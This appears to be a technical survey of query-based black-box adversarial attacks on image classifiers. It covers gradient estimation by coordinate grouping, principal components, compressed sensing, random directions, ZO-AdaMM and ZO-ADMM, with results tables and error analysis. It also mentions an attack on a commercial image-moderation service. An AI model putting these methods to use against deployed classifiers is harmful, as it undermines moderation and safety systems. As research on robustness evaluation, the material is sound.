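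By the same kind of calculation, groups of eight should get about 61% of the signs right, close to the 60% in the experiment. The grouped estimate has an advantage, however, because a steep slope usually determines the sign of its group's mean. Most of the wrong signs therefore fall on values with shallow slopes, where they have little effect.

Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which the correct signs belonged to the steepest slopes instead of a random selection. If the slopes are normally distributed, the steepest 20% account for 44% of the sum of absolute slopes, so getting those signs right should help more than twice as much as getting a random 20% right. A real attacker does not know in advance which slopes are steepest, and importance sampling is an attempt to guess them.

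### Directions taken from other images

Bhagoji and colleagues also replaced the random groups with principal components. Principal component analysis takes a collection of images and finds the pattern along which they differ most, then the pattern at right angles to it along which they differ most, and so on. In photographs the leading patterns are usually broad areas of light and dark. The attacker measures the slope along each of the first $p$ patterns $u_1,\dots,u_p$, scaled to length 1, and adds up the results:

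$$\hat g=\sum_{j=1}^{p}\frac{f(x+hu_j)-f(x-hu_j)}{2h}\,u_j$$

Estimating the gradient's projection on those $p$ patterns takes $2p$ queries. Bhagoji and colleagues used 100 components on MNIST. Their set-up description also gives 100 for CIFAR-10, but their results list 400 components and about 800 queries, which matches two queries per component. If the gradient were spread evenly over all patterns, 400 of the 3,072 components would keep 13% of its squared length, about as much as groups of eight coordinates. The method does better only to the extent that the network reacts to the broad patterns that distinguish one photograph from another.

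To compute the components, the attacker needs images that resemble the training data. Bhagoji and colleagues say an advantage of their attacks is that they don't require a representative dataset, which is true of random grouping but not of this variant.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The table gives the results of untargeted attacks on a small convolutional network for MNIST and on ResNet-32, which classified 92.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The L2 norms for CIFAR-10 are converted to pixel values between 0 and 1. The query counts cover the full number of steps, not only the queries needed for a first success.

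| Attack | MNIST: success | L2 | Queries | CIFAR-10: success | L2 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single step, every coordinate | 92.9% | 6.1 | 1,568 | 86.0% | 1.61 | 6,144 |
| Single step, groups of 8 | 61.5% | 6.0 | 196 | 66.8% | 1.58 | 768 |
| Iterative, every coordinate | 100% | 2.1 | 62,720 | 100% | 0.26 | 61,440 |
| Iterative, groups of 8 | 98.4% | 1.9 | 8,000 | 99.0% | 0.32 | 7,680 |

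Grouping lowers the success rate of a single-step attack by 19 to 31 percentage points but hardly affects that of an iterative attack. An iterative attack draws new groups at every step, so a value given the wrong sign in one step will probably get the right one in most others, and the errors partly cancel. On CIFAR-10, a grouped iterative attack needs only a quarter more queries than computing one exact gradient, and it succeeds far more often than a single step along that gradient.

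Single-step targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 usually fail even with exact gradients. The white-box version succeeded in 23.5% of attempts on ResNet-32 and 27.6% on the wider ResNet-28-10. With ten steps, random grouping reached 97% and 94%. Principal components had done slightly better than random groups in a single step, but with ten steps they reached only 81% and 72%, with nearly twice the distortion. A likely reason is that the components stay the same throughout the attack, so the attacker never measures the part of the gradient outside them.

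These targeted rates may be less precise than they look. Bhagoji and colleagues say they attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, but all eight targeted rates for grouping and principal components are whole percentages, which would be very unlikely with 1,000 images. *Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (Bhagoji, He and colleagues, 2017), the first version of the study, used 100 images for the iterative attacks. With 100 images, the standard error on a rate of 81% is about four points. The gap of 16 to 22 points between the two methods is still too wide to be chance.

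The ranking changed on MNIST networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses adversarial examples to make a network harder to fool. Against two such networks, the iterative attack succeeded in about 51% of cases with principal components and in 28% and 32% with groups. Measuring every coordinate gave 77% and 96%. So the fixed components are not always worse than groups, and grouping lowers the success rate more when the network is harder to attack. The white-box attack fooled a third network, trained on examples from the iterative attack, in 11% of cases, and no estimate of the gradient did noticeably better.

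Bhagoji and colleagues report that ZOO uses about 1.5 million queries per image on MNIST and 510,000 on CIFAR-10, 192 and 67 times as many as their grouped attack. These figures equal the number of queries in two full trials of the constant $c$ at ZOO's settings, so they appear to be calculated rather than counted. ZOO's task is also harder because it tries to minimize the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, its untargeted perturbations had an average L2 norm of 0.20, compared with 0.32 for the grouped attack, though on a different network.

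They also used random grouping successfully against a commercial image-moderation service that returned its scores.

Neither method removes the dependence on image size. Groups of eight on Inception-v3 would require 67,052 queries per gradient. To stay at 768 queries, the attacker would need groups of 699. If the slopes were independent, one step would have less than 4% of the effect of a step with exact signs. Bhagoji and colleagues did not report tests on ImageNet.

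### Recovering a sparse gradient

Averaging the slopes in a group loses the differences between them. But if nearly all of those slopes are zero, an attacker can work out the few nonzero ones from a small number of combined measurements. Compressed sensing, a technique from signal processing, is based on this idea. Cai, Lou and colleagues (2021) used it to build an attack called ZO-BCD in *A Zeroth-Order Block Coordinate Descent Algorithm for Huge-Scale Black-Box Optimization*.

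If only one of eight variables has a non-zero slope, 1.2, random grouping would give all eight a slope of 0.15. The attacker can instead change all eight at once four times, raising some and lowering others, so that each variable has its own pattern of signs beginning with a plus. If the measured slopes are 1.2, 1.2, −1.2 and 1.2, the non-zero slope must belong to the variable with the pattern plus, plus, minus, plus, and it must be 1.2. Four forward differences have then recovered all eight slopes exactly. If two or three slopes were non-zero, their patterns would mix and the attacker would need more measurements. Four measurements could not separate eight non-zero slopes.

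ZO-BCD does this for one block of variables at a time:

1. Divide all the variables at random into $J$ blocks of equal size.
2. Pick a block at random.
3. Take $m$ forward differences, each along a random vector that moves every variable in the block up or down by the same amount.
4. Find a list of slopes with at most $s$ non-zero entries that fits the $m$ measurements as closely as possible.
5. Move the block's variables against those slopes, and return to step 2.

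For step 4, Cai and colleagues used the existing algorithm CoSaMP, which estimates which entries are non-zero, fits their values to the measurements and then revises the estimate. The number of measurements required grows in proportion to $s$ but only with the logarithm of the block size. In the image attack, a block had 170 variables and $s$ was 10, so 52 measurements were enough, compared with 170 if each slope were measured separately. Working in blocks also reduces the computation, because the attacker never has to solve for the whole gradient at once. Because the blocks are random, the non-zero slopes should be spread fairly evenly among them.

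Cai and colleagues applied the attack to wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. A wavelet transform represents an image as a sum of small local patterns at several scales, and each coefficient measures how strongly one pattern is present. The attacker changes some coefficients and converts the result back to pixels before each query. Cai and colleagues expected the gradient to be sparser in these variables. Changing a few coefficients also alters many pixels, which looks more natural than altering a few isolated ones. The transform increased the number of variables from 268,203 to 676,353. In one version, they attacked only the coefficients larger than 0.05, about 90,000 per image.

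The attacks were untargeted and used 1,000 ImageNet images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, with a limit of 10,000 queries per image. The table shows the average number of queries up to the first success. ZO-SCD is coordinate descent as in ZOO, and ZORO is an earlier method that recovers the whole gradient by compressed sensing.

| Method | Success | L2 | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SCD | 78% | 57.5 | 2,400 |
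| ZO-AdaMM | 81% | 28.2 | 1,720 |
| ZORO | 90% | 21.1 | 2,950 |
| ZO-BCD | 92% | 14.1 | 2,131 |
| ZO-BCD, large coefficients only | 96% | 13.7 | 1,662 |

ZO-BCD had the highest success rates and the lowest distortion in this comparison, but its distortion was still high. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, an L2 norm of 14 corresponds to about seven brightness levels per value, four times the distortion in ZOO's attack on the bagel image. The perturbations were also fragile. Up to 79% of the attacked images regained their correct label when Cai and colleagues applied a cosine transform, set the small coefficients to zero and inverted the transform.

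The theory's explanation of why the method works is doubtful. The proof requires a convex loss and a gradient with a fixed maximum number of non-zero entries at every image. Cai and colleagues leave the more realistic case, in which most slopes are small but not zero, to future work. Even if these assumptions held, the guarantee would not cover the image attack. It requires that no block receive much more than its share of the non-zero slopes, and the proof bounds the probability that one does by $2J\,e^{-0.01\,s_{\text{total}}/(3J)}$, where $s_{\text{total}}$ is the number of non-zero slopes across all blocks. With 4,000 blocks and 5% of the slopes non-zero, which is close to the settings they used, the bound is about 7,800, which is uninformative because a probability never exceeds 1.

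There is also direct evidence against sparsity. Ilyas and colleagues had considered compressed sensing for attacks and rejected it. They took the gradients of Inception-v3 on 5,000 ImageNet images and measured the share of their squared length that lay in the largest entries. They found no significant sparsity in pixels, wavelet coefficients or principal components. Cai and colleagues consider approximate sparsity a reasonable assumption, citing their own earlier work. The two groups used different wavelets and may have differentiated different losses, so their findings don't contradict each other outright, but the measurement on 5,000 images makes exact sparsity very unlikely.

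A test with different values of $s$ supports the same conclusion. When Cai and colleagues assumed that 1% of the slopes were non-zero, the average L2 norm was 22.6. It fell to 16.5 at 2.5%, 14.0 at 5% and 13.1 at 10%. If only a few slopes mattered, allowing for more of them should soon have stopped helping. More likely, the recovered slopes roughly approximate a dense gradient, which is good enough for an untargeted attack. The low distortion may be largely due to the wavelets. In a separate test on audio clips, ZO-BCD without wavelets fooled a speech classifier every time, but the noise it added was on average louder than the recording.

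### Changing only a few values

Another group of methods assumes nothing about the gradient and requires the perturbation itself to be sparse. After each step, the attacker keeps the $k$ largest changes and sets the rest to zero, an operation called hard thresholding. This can move the perturbation away from the best sparse solution. If that solution changes 20 values and the attacker keeps 60, one round of thresholding can increase the perturbation's squared distance from it by a factor of up to 2.4. Errors in the estimated gradient add to the problem, so an earlier method had to average slopes over a minimum number of random directions to guarantee convergence.

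*New Insight of Variance Reduce in Zero-Order Hard-Thresholding* (Yuan, de Vazelhes and colleagues, 2024) removed that minimum by reusing earlier gradient estimates to correct new ones, which reduces their variance. The paper tested three versions of the method on a fixed CIFAR-10 network. Each version had to find one perturbation, changing at most 60 of the 3,072 values, that would make the network mislabel ten different pictures of aeroplanes. Each attack stopped after about 600 queries, enough for about 55 gradient estimates on single images. The best version fooled the network on seven pictures. Ten pictures from one class are too few to rank the three versions, and a small CIFAR-10 network is a much easier target than the ImageNet models that ZOO and ZO-BCD attacked.

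## Estimating the gradient along random directions

AutoZOOM measures the slope along a single random direction that changes every value at once. The attacker draws a vector $u$ of length 1, with all directions equally likely, moves the image a distance $\beta$ along it and compares the objective there with its current value. The gradient estimate is the direction itself, multiplied by the measured slope and a scale factor $b$:

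$$g=b\,\frac{f(x+\beta u)-f(x)}{\beta}\,u$$

Here $f$ stands for the whole objective, including the distortion term. The attacker can reduce the noise by averaging over $q$ directions:

$$\bar g=\frac1q\sum_{j=1}^{q}g_j$$

The estimate takes $q+1$ queries because all the forward differences use the same value at the current image. Tu and colleagues set $\beta=1/d$ and chose $b=q$ based on an error bound.

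### Why a vector built from one slope helps

Suppose an image has only two values and the gradient is (3, 4). The slope along $u$ is then $3u_1+4u_2$, which is 3 along (1, 0) and 4 along (0, 1). Multiplying each direction by its slope gives (3, 0) and (0, 4). Their average is (1.5, 2), half the gradient.

The diagonals give the same average, (1.5, 2). Along (0.71, 0.71) the slope is 4.95 and the vector is (3.5, 3.5). Along (0.71, −0.71) the slope is −0.71 and the vector is (−0.5, 0.5). Any other perpendicular pair would also give this average, because the two vectors are the gradient's components along perpendicular axes and so add up to the gradient. A random direction is equally likely to be either member of a randomly turned pair, so the average over random directions is also half the gradient. With $d$ values there are $d$ perpendicular directions, and the average is the gradient divided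 by $d$. Setting $b=d$ corrects the length, while a smaller $b$ gives a shorter vector that on average still points along the gradient.

A single estimate can be far from the true gradient. For example, the vector (−0.5, 0.5) has the wrong sign for the first value. But its dot product with the gradient is 0.5. This product always equals the square of the measured slope, so it can't be negative. Apart from finite-difference error, a small enough step against the estimate therefore never raises a smooth objective.

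Leaving out $f(x)$ and using $f(x+\beta u)\,u/\beta$ takes one query per direction. The average doesn't change, since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, but the estimate is much noisier. If the objective is 4 and $\beta=0.001$, the direction (1, 0) gives (4003, 0) and its opposite gives (−3997, 0). Averaging the two gives the correct first component, 3, but only because the two large values nearly cancel.

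For a loss with kinks, the estimate measures the slope of a smoothed loss. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* that with $b=d$ the average estimate is exactly the gradient of $f$ averaged over a ball of radius $\beta$ around the image.

### Gaussian vectors, random signs and evolution strategies

Nesterov and Spokoiny analysed the same forward difference with a Gaussian vector $v$, whose values are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1:

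$$\frac{f(x+hv)-f(x)}{h}\,v$$

Write $v=ru$, where $r$ is the vector's length and $u$ its direction. The estimate becomes

$$r^2\,\frac{f(x+hr\,u)-f(x)}{hr}\,u$$

The Gaussian estimate is the sphere estimate with interval $hr$ and scale $r^2$, where $r$ is the length of the Gaussian vector. The average of $r^2$ is $d$, so the Gaussian version needs no separate factor of $d$. On a full-size Inception-v3 image, $r$ is 518, give or take 0.7, so the two versions are practically the same once the intervals match. The difference matters mainly in proofs. The ZO-AdaMM paper uses the sphere because its convergence analysis requires bounded estimates.

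SPSA, short for simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, dates from the 1980s and draws each value of its vector $\Delta$ as +1 or −1 by coin toss:

$$\hat g_i=\frac{f(x+h\Delta)-f(x-h\Delta)}{2h\,\Delta_i}$$

Since $\Delta_i$ is ±1, dividing by it is the same as multiplying by it. In the two-value example, the pattern (1, 1) gives (7, 7) and (1, −1) gives (−1, 1), which average to the full gradient (3, 4).

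Natural evolution strategies (NES) start from a different idea. The attacker imagines a Gaussian cloud of images around the current one and moves the centre of the cloud so as to lower the average loss. The slope of that average is the noisy one-query formula. Ilyas, Engstrom, Athalye and Lin used NES in a 2018 attack on ImageNet classifiers and drew the samples in opposite pairs, $v$ and $-v$. Each pair then combines into a central difference:

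$$\frac{1}{2qh}\sum_{j=1}^{q}\big[f(x+hv_j)-f(x-hv_j)\big]v_j$$

| Estimator | Random vector | Length | Difference | Scale for an average equal to the gradient | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere (AutoZOOM) | any direction | 1 | forward | $d$ | $q+1$ |
| Gaussian | normal values | about $\sqrt d$ | forward | 1 | $q+1$ |
| NES, opposite pairs | normal values | about $\sqrt d$ | central | 1 | $2q$ |
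| SPSA | random ±1 | exactly $\sqrt d$ | central | 1 | $2q$ |

NES with opposite pairs gives the same estimate as a central difference along Gaussian directions. SPSA also uses a central difference, but its vectors can point only to the corners of a cube. The NES estimate is therefore a finite difference, although Tu and colleagues treated the NES attack as parallel work because they considered its evolutionary step to fall outside gradient descent by finite differences. AutoZOOM differs from the NES attack in its scaling, its forward differences, its smaller search space and the way it changes $q$ during the attack.

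### AutoZOOM's two phases

AutoZOOM starts with $q=1$, the setting that needs the fewest queries, at two per iteration. It keeps this setting until the classifier first assigns the target label to the image. It then raises $q$ and uses the remaining queries to reduce the distortion.

Rough estimates do less harm in the first phase, because any movement towards the target label helps. In the second phase, the attacker tries to shrink the perturbation, and the noise in each step probably adds distortion because it changes all the variables. On ImageNet, Tu and colleagues found that values of $q$ slightly above 1 led to lower final distortion than $q=1$, but that the gain levelled off at $q=4$, or five queries per iteration. They based this on curves of average distortion for attacks through an autoencoder, so $q=4$ is a sensible default for that set-up and not a general optimum. On MNIST and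 CIFAR-10, using $q=1$ throughout gave about the same distortion as ZOO.

On ImageNet, the weight of the attack loss ($c$ in the objective, $\lambda$ in Tu and colleagues' notation) starts at 10, before the tenfold increases and later halvings. It changes every 1,000 iterations on ImageNet and every 100 on the small images. For example, an ImageNet attack that first succeeds at iteration 1,400 has a weight of 100 at that point. The weight then returns to 10, Adam's averages restart from zero, and the halving begins.

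The published rule never raises the weight after the first success. After 20 halvings the weight is about 0.00001, so the distortion term dominates and the image drifts back towards the original. The attacker loses only queries, because AutoZOOM returns the least distorted successful image from the whole run, but this could waste much of the 100,000-iteration allowance on ImageNet.

The starting weight has a large effect. The table shows average query counts for 450 targeted attacks on MNIST. Both methods searched a 14 × 14 grid and enlarged it to full size.

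| Starting weight | ZOO, first success | AutoZOOM, first success | AutoZOOM, low distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 35,738 | 2,466 | 3,942 |
| 1 | 16,533 | 880 | 2,320 |
| 10 | 13,325 | 612 | 4,729 |

With a weight of 10, the attack reaches its first success soonest but is slowest to bring distortion below a fixed per-pixel threshold. The middle value is the best compromise.

Both methods used the same grid, so the smaller search space can't explain the gap between them. With a starting weight of 10, AutoZOOM needed about 306 iterations and ZOO only 52, but each of ZOO's iterations took 256 queries. The comparison is somewhat unfair to ZOO because its step size was only 0.002. It updated each of the 196 variables about 34 times before succeeding, which at that step size moves a variable by about 0.07. ZOO's targeted MNIST perturbations average about 0.07 per pixel, so it succeeded almost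 as soon as its step size allowed. Chen and colleagues had used a step size of 0.01 on these images, and a larger step here would probably have saved ZOO many queries.

### Adam and sign descent

AutoZOOM passes its gradient estimates to Adam. Every variable gets a new slope in every iteration, so Adam doesn't need the separate counters used in ZOO. Adam's normalisation also cancels any constant scale $b$ in the estimates.

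ZO-signSGD makes every update the way Adam makes its first, by the full step size and according to the sign of the slope:

$$x\leftarrow x-\eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g)$$

With one random direction ($q=1$), the measured slope only determines whether the image moves with or against a random pattern of signs. Averaging over more directions lets the signs of individual values carry some information. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2019) reported in *signSGD via Zeroth-Order Oracle* that their method produced better attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 than earlier gradient-free methods. They also proved that it needs about $\sqrt d$ times as many iterations as sign descent with exact gradients, or about 518 times as many for a full-size Inception-v3 image. This factor compares worst-case guarantees and doesn't predict how many iterations a particular attack will need.

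Near a minimum, the true slopes are small, so noise determines most of the signs, but sign descent still moves every value by the full $\eta$. The method therefore only gets close to a solution unless the step size shrinks and the estimates become more accurate.

### ZO-AdaMM

ZO-AdaMM is a variant of Adam for random-direction estimates. With the settings from the per-image attacks, and all operations applied to each value separately, the update is

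$$M\leftarrow0.9M+0.1\bar g,\qquad v\leftarrow0.3v+0.7\bar g^2,\qquad \hat v\leftarrow\max(\hat v,v)$$

$$x\leftarrow\Pi\!\left(x-\frac{0.01}{\sqrt t}\,\frac{M}{\sqrt{\hat v}}\right)$$

where $t$ is the iteration number and $\Pi$ returns the image to the valid range. Adam's usual weight for old squared slopes is 0.999, but values between 0.3 and 0.5 worked better here. The maximum prevents $\hat v$ from falling, so one very large estimate permanently shortens the steps for that value.

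The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab paper tested the method with untargeted attacks on Inception-v3, using 100 random ImageNet images, 1,000 iterations and $q=10$. The researchers tuned the step size of each competing method. Some attacks used the tanh substitution to keep pixels in range, and the rest used projection. ZO-SGD is plain gradient descent, ZO-PSGD adds projection, and ZO-NES is projected sign descent on NES estimates.

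| Method | Pixel limits | Success | Iterations to first success | Squared L2, first success | Squared L2, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZO-SCD | tanh | 78% | 240 | 57.9 | 57.5 |
| ZO-SGD | tanh | 78% | 159 | 38.4 | 37.9 |
| ZO-signSGD | tanh | 74% | 179 | 23.0 | 28.5 |
| ZO-AdaMM | tanh | 81% | 173 | 28.6 | 28.2 |
| ZO-PSGD | projection | 78% | 112 | 60.3 | 58.1 |
| ZO-NES | projection | 82% | 229 | 82.8 | 84.4 |
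| ZO-AdaMM | projection | 78% | 197 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

With only 100 images, the success rates hardly distinguish the methods, but the distortions do. Under tanh, ZO-AdaMM's final squared distortion was about a quarter lower than that of plain gradient descent. Under projection, it was less than half that of ZO-PSGD. ZO-signSGD had the smallest perturbations under tanh at first success, but they then grew by 24%, as expected when steps stay noisy near a solution.

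These figures also cast doubt on the comparison in which ZO-BCD had the lowest distortion. Cai and colleagues listed 57.5 for ZO-SCD and 28.2 for ZO-AdaMM as plain L2 norms. Their query counts are about ten times the iteration counts above, so they probably took the numbers from this experiment. If the values are squared norms, as labelled here, the norms are about 7.6 and 5.3, both well below ZO-BCD's 14.1.

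ZO-SGD reached its first successful attack slightly sooner than ZO-AdaMM, although the 2025 review *Machine Learning Algorithms for Improving Black Box Optimization Solvers* describes ZO-AdaMM as converging faster than the older methods. In a small test in the 2020 primer by Liu and colleagues, ZO-AdaMM took 6 to 13 times as many queries as ZO-PSGD on each of six ImageNet images, but its reported distortion was 4 to 27 times lower.

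ZO-AdaMM had a clearer lead when a single perturbation had to fool the network on many images. After 40,000 iterations on 100 images, it succeeded on 84% with a squared distortion of 38.4. ZO-PSGD reached 78% with a distortion of 49.9, and ZO-NES reached 74% with 67.7.

Researchers still use ZO-AdaMM as an update rule when they test better gradient estimates. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced ZoAR, which reduces the variance of the estimates. With ZO-AdaMM updates, ZoAR fooled an MNIST network 5.92 times faster, in iterations, than ordinary random-direction estimates. The speed-up may not carry over to Inception-v3.

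### Splitting the loss from the distortion

AutoZOOM estimates the slope of the whole objective, although the attacker can calculate the distortion term exactly. ZO-ADMM avoids this waste. ADMM, the alternating direction method of multipliers, splits a difficult problem into parts and forces their solutions to agree. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On the Design of Black-box Adversarial Examples by Leveraging Gradient-free Optimization*, keep two copies of the perturbation. One copy, $\delta$, handles the attack loss, and the other, $z$, handles the distortion and the pixel limits. A third vector, $y$, accumulates the disagreement between them. Each iteration has three steps:

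1. Set $z$ to $\frac{\rho}{2\gamma+\rho}\left(\delta-\frac{y}{\rho}\right)$ and clip it to the limits. Here $\gamma$ is the weight of the squared distortion and $\rho$ the penalty for disagreement. This takes no queries.
2. Estimate the gradient $\bar g$ of the attack loss alone at $x_0+\delta$, and update $\delta\leftarrow\dfrac{\tau\delta+\rho z+y-\bar g}{\tau+\rho}$. The number $\tau$ grows over time, so the steps shrink.
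3. Update $y\leftarrow y+\rho(z-\delta)$.

With the MNIST settings, $\rho=10$ and $\gamma=1$, the first step shrinks every value by a sixth before clipping. On ImageNet, where $\rho=1{,}000$, it shrinks them by only 0.2%. The attacker can use a different measure of distortion by changing only this step. When Zhao and colleagues penalized the number of changed pixels on MNIST, the attack changed 18.5 pixels on average, compared with 483 when it minimized the L2 norm.

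Their main test used Inception-v3 and 100 ImageNet images, with nine random target labels for each image in the targeted attacks. They set $q=20$, which takes 21 queries per iteration, and limited the change in any value to 0.05. Untargeted attacks succeeded 98% of the time and took 891 queries on average, while targeted attacks succeeded 97% of the time and took 16,058. The NES attack took 4,785 queries for untargeted attacks and 34,128 for targeted ones, with success rates of 100% and 98%. An appendix gives targeted query counts ten times as high for both methods, without an explanation, so the ratio between the two methods' counts is more reliable than the counts themselves.

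ZO-ADMM needs fewer queries than ZOO, more likely because of its random-direction estimate than for the reason Zhao and colleagues give, which is that it solves the second step with one gradient estimate instead of thousands. Their reason explains why ZO-ADMM needs fewer queries than a naive version of ADMM, but ZOO doesn't solve such a subproblem either. On MNIST, ZO-ADMM first succeeded after 494 queries, close to AutoZOOM's 612, though AutoZOOM searched fewer variables. The splitting seems to help more with distortion. When Zhao and colleagues compared the two attacks at equal L2 distortion, AutoZOOM needed about three times as many queries as ZO-ADMM on all three datasets.

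### Testing defences with SPSA

Random-direction estimates are also useful to people who have the network's weights. Some defences make the gradient from backpropagation useless, for example by adding a processing step with zero slope almost everywhere. A white-box attack that relies on this gradient then fails, and the network looks robust even though small changes to the image can still alter the label. A finite difference uses only the network's outputs, and with a wide enough interval it can still find a direction that lowers the attack loss.

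Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues used SPSA for this purpose in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018). Their gradient-free attacks reduced the accuracy of several recently proposed defences to near zero. Although a successful attack proves that a defence is weak, a failed one is little evidence that the defence is strong, because the gradient estimates may have been too noisy.

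Since 2020, evaluators have commonly used AutoAttack, a fixed set of three white-box attacks and one score-based attack, Square Attack. Square Attack doesn't estimate a gradient. It changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if the loss falls. *Evaluation of Four Black-box Adversarial Attacks and Some Query-efficient Improvement Analysis* (2022) compared it with ZO-signSGD on three ImageNet networks under an L∞ limit. Square Attack failed on at most 0.5% of images and took 31 to 217 queries on average, while ZO-signSGD failed on 2.2% to 10.6% and took 687 to 927. Both attacks only had to stay within the limit. Square Attack's large, abrupt changes suit that task better than they suit the search for a minimal L2 perturbation, which is what ZOO and AutoZOOM do.

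## How estimator variance limits progress

A random-direction estimate points along the gradient on average, but any single estimate is mostly noise. On a full-size Inception-v3 image, an estimate scaled so that its average equals the true gradient typically has an error 518 times the gradient's length. The size of this error determines how much an attacker can lower the loss with a given number of queries.

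### The error of an averaged estimate

Write $a$ for the true gradient, and suppose that $\beta$ is small enough for the finite difference to give the slope along $u$ exactly. One estimate is then

$$g=b\,(a\cdot u)\,u.$$

Since $u$ has length 1 and all directions are equally likely, the squared slope $(a\cdot u)^2$ averages $\|a\|^2/d$. The estimate averages $(b/d)\,a$, and its squared length averages $b^2\|a\|^2/d$. The variance is the difference between that figure and the squared length of the average:

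$$\frac{b^2}{d}\|a\|^2-\frac{b^2}{d^2}\|a\|^2=\frac{b^2(d-1)}{d^2}\|a\|^2.$$

Averaging over $q$ independent directions divides the variance by $q$. It does nothing about the length of the average estimate, which is $b/d$ times that of the gradient. The mean squared error, as a share of the gradient's squared length, is therefore

$$\frac{\mathbb E\|\bar g-a\|^2}{\|a\|^2}=\Big(1-\frac bd\Big)^2+\frac{b^2(d-1)}{q\,d^2}.$$

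With $b=d$ the first term vanishes and the second is $(d-1)/q$. On a full-size image that comes to 268,202 for one direction and 2,682 for a hundred. A smaller $b$ makes the average too short but reduces the noise. Setting the derivative with respect to $b$ to zero gives the best compromise and its error:

$$b^*=\frac{dq}{q+d-1},\qquad \text{error}=\frac{d-1}{q+d-1}.$$

For one direction, $b^*$ is exactly 1 and the error is 0.999996. For a hundred directions, $b^*$ is 99.96 and the error is 0.9996. An attacker who made no queries and guessed a gradient of zero would have an error of 1. The best scale keeps the error low mainly by shrinking the estimate almost to zero.

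### AutoZOOM's error bound

Tu and colleagues based their choice of $b=q$ on an upper bound for the same error, their Theorem 1:

$$\mathbb E\|\bar g-a\|^2\le 4\Big(\frac{b^2}{d^2}+\frac{b^2}{dq}+\frac{(b-d)^2}{d^2}\Big)\|a\|^2+\frac{2q+1}{q}\,b^2\beta^2L^2$$

Here $L$ is a constant such that moving the image by a distance $r$ changes the gradient by at most $Lr$. The last term is the finite-difference error, which a small $\beta$ makes negligible. Strictly speaking, the theorem doesn't cover ReLU networks, because their gradient jumps at every kink, so no finite $L$ exists.

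The sum in brackets is smallest at $b^*=dq/(2q+d)$, where it equals $(q+d)/(2q+d)$. When $q$ is far below $d$, this is about 1, and the factor in front makes the bound about four times the error of guessing zero. As $q$ grows without limit, the sum falls to 1/2 and the bound to twice the error of guessing zero, so the bound is never low enough to prove that the estimate beats that guess. The exact error does fall to zero, with $b$ approaching $d$. Minimizing the bound instead makes $b$ approach $d/2$, which gives an estimate half the right length.

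The choice $b=q$ still holds for small $q$, because both formulas then give $b^*\approx q$. Tu and colleagues also correctly point out that with $b=q$ the bracket stays near 1 for any $d$ and $q$, but this is only because all estimates from a few directions are about equally bad by this measure.

### Why the steps still lower the loss

Squared error poorly predicts whether a step will help. An estimate almost perpendicular to the gradient has an error near 1 but can still have a small component along the gradient. That component is never negative, so it adds up over many steps, while the perpendicular components partly cancel. As long as the gradient barely changes, taking a hundred small steps, each along an estimate from one direction, moves the image to the same place as taking one step along the average of all hundred estimates.

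The cosine of the angle between estimate and gradient measures this useful component without regard to length. Dividing the squared average of $\bar g\cdot a$ by $\|a\|^2$ and by the average squared length of $\bar g$ gives

$$\cos^2\approx\frac{q}{q+d-1}.$$

For $q=1$ this is the exact average, $1/d$. It also equals 1 minus the smallest possible error from the previous formula, so an error of 0.9996 corresponds to a squared cosine of 0.0004. The table gives the cosine itself for a full-size image and for an attack space of 32 × 32 × 3 variables.

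| Directions $q$ | Queries | Cosine, $d$ = 268,203 | Cosine, $d'$ = 3,072 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| 100 | 101 | 0.019 | 0.18 |
| 3,072 | 3,073 | 0.11 | 0.71 |

A single direction in the full-size space is typically 89.9° from the gradient there, and the average of a hundred directions in the smaller space is about 80° from that space's gradient. The two columns refer to different gradients. In the smaller space, the attacker follows the slope of the loss along each of the 3,072 variables, and a perturbation built from these slopes may not lower the loss as fast as the best full-size perturbation.

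The constant $b$ hardly matters for the cosine or the attack. In plain gradient descent, an attacker who halves $b$ and doubles the step size makes exactly the same move. Adam's normalisation also cancels $b$, except for the effect of the tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero. With $b=1$ and a gradient of length 1, a typical entry of a full-size estimate is 0.0000037, which is hundreds of times larger than that constant. AutoZOOM changes $b$ along with $q$ after the first success, but it also restarts Adam's averages then, so they don't mix estimates on two scales.

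Random directions also take away much of what Adam usually adds, a separate step size for each variable. A formula from Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, gives the mean square of entry $i$ of a single estimate:

$$\mathbb E\,g_i^2=\frac{b^2\big(\|a\|^2+2a_i^2\big)}{d(d+2)}$$

In AutoZOOM, nearly all of the mean square of each value's gradient estimate comes from the length of the whole gradient. If one value's slope is ten times the typical slope, its mean square on a full-size image is only 0.07% higher than that of the other values. In ZOO, it would be 100 times higher, and Adam would correct for the difference. AutoZOOM's version of Adam is therefore close to ordinary gradient descent with momentum and an automatic overall step size.

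### Coordinates against random directions

On a smooth loss, the same averages show how much a step can achieve. For a step of size $s$ along the estimate,

$$f(x-s\bar g)\le f(x)-s\,a\cdot\bar g+\frac L2 s^2\|\bar g\|^2.$$

The middle term is the progress along the gradient, and the last is the most that curvature can take back. Inserting the averages and choosing the best $s$ gives a guaranteed expected decrease of

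$$\frac{\|a\|^2}{2L}\cdot\frac{q}{q+d-1}.$$

An exact gradient would guarantee progress of $\|a\|^2/2L$, so the squared cosine is the fraction of that progress that remains. The best step size is $b^*/(bL)$. With $b=d$ and one direction, this step size is $d$ times smaller than the one an exact gradient allows.

Now suppose that the attacker measures $B$ randomly chosen coordinates exactly and moves only those. Both $a\cdot\bar g$ and $\|\bar g\|^2$ then average $(B/d)\|a\|^2$, the best step size is $1/L$, and the guaranteed expected decrease is

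$$\frac{\|a\|^2}{2L}\cdot\frac Bd.$$

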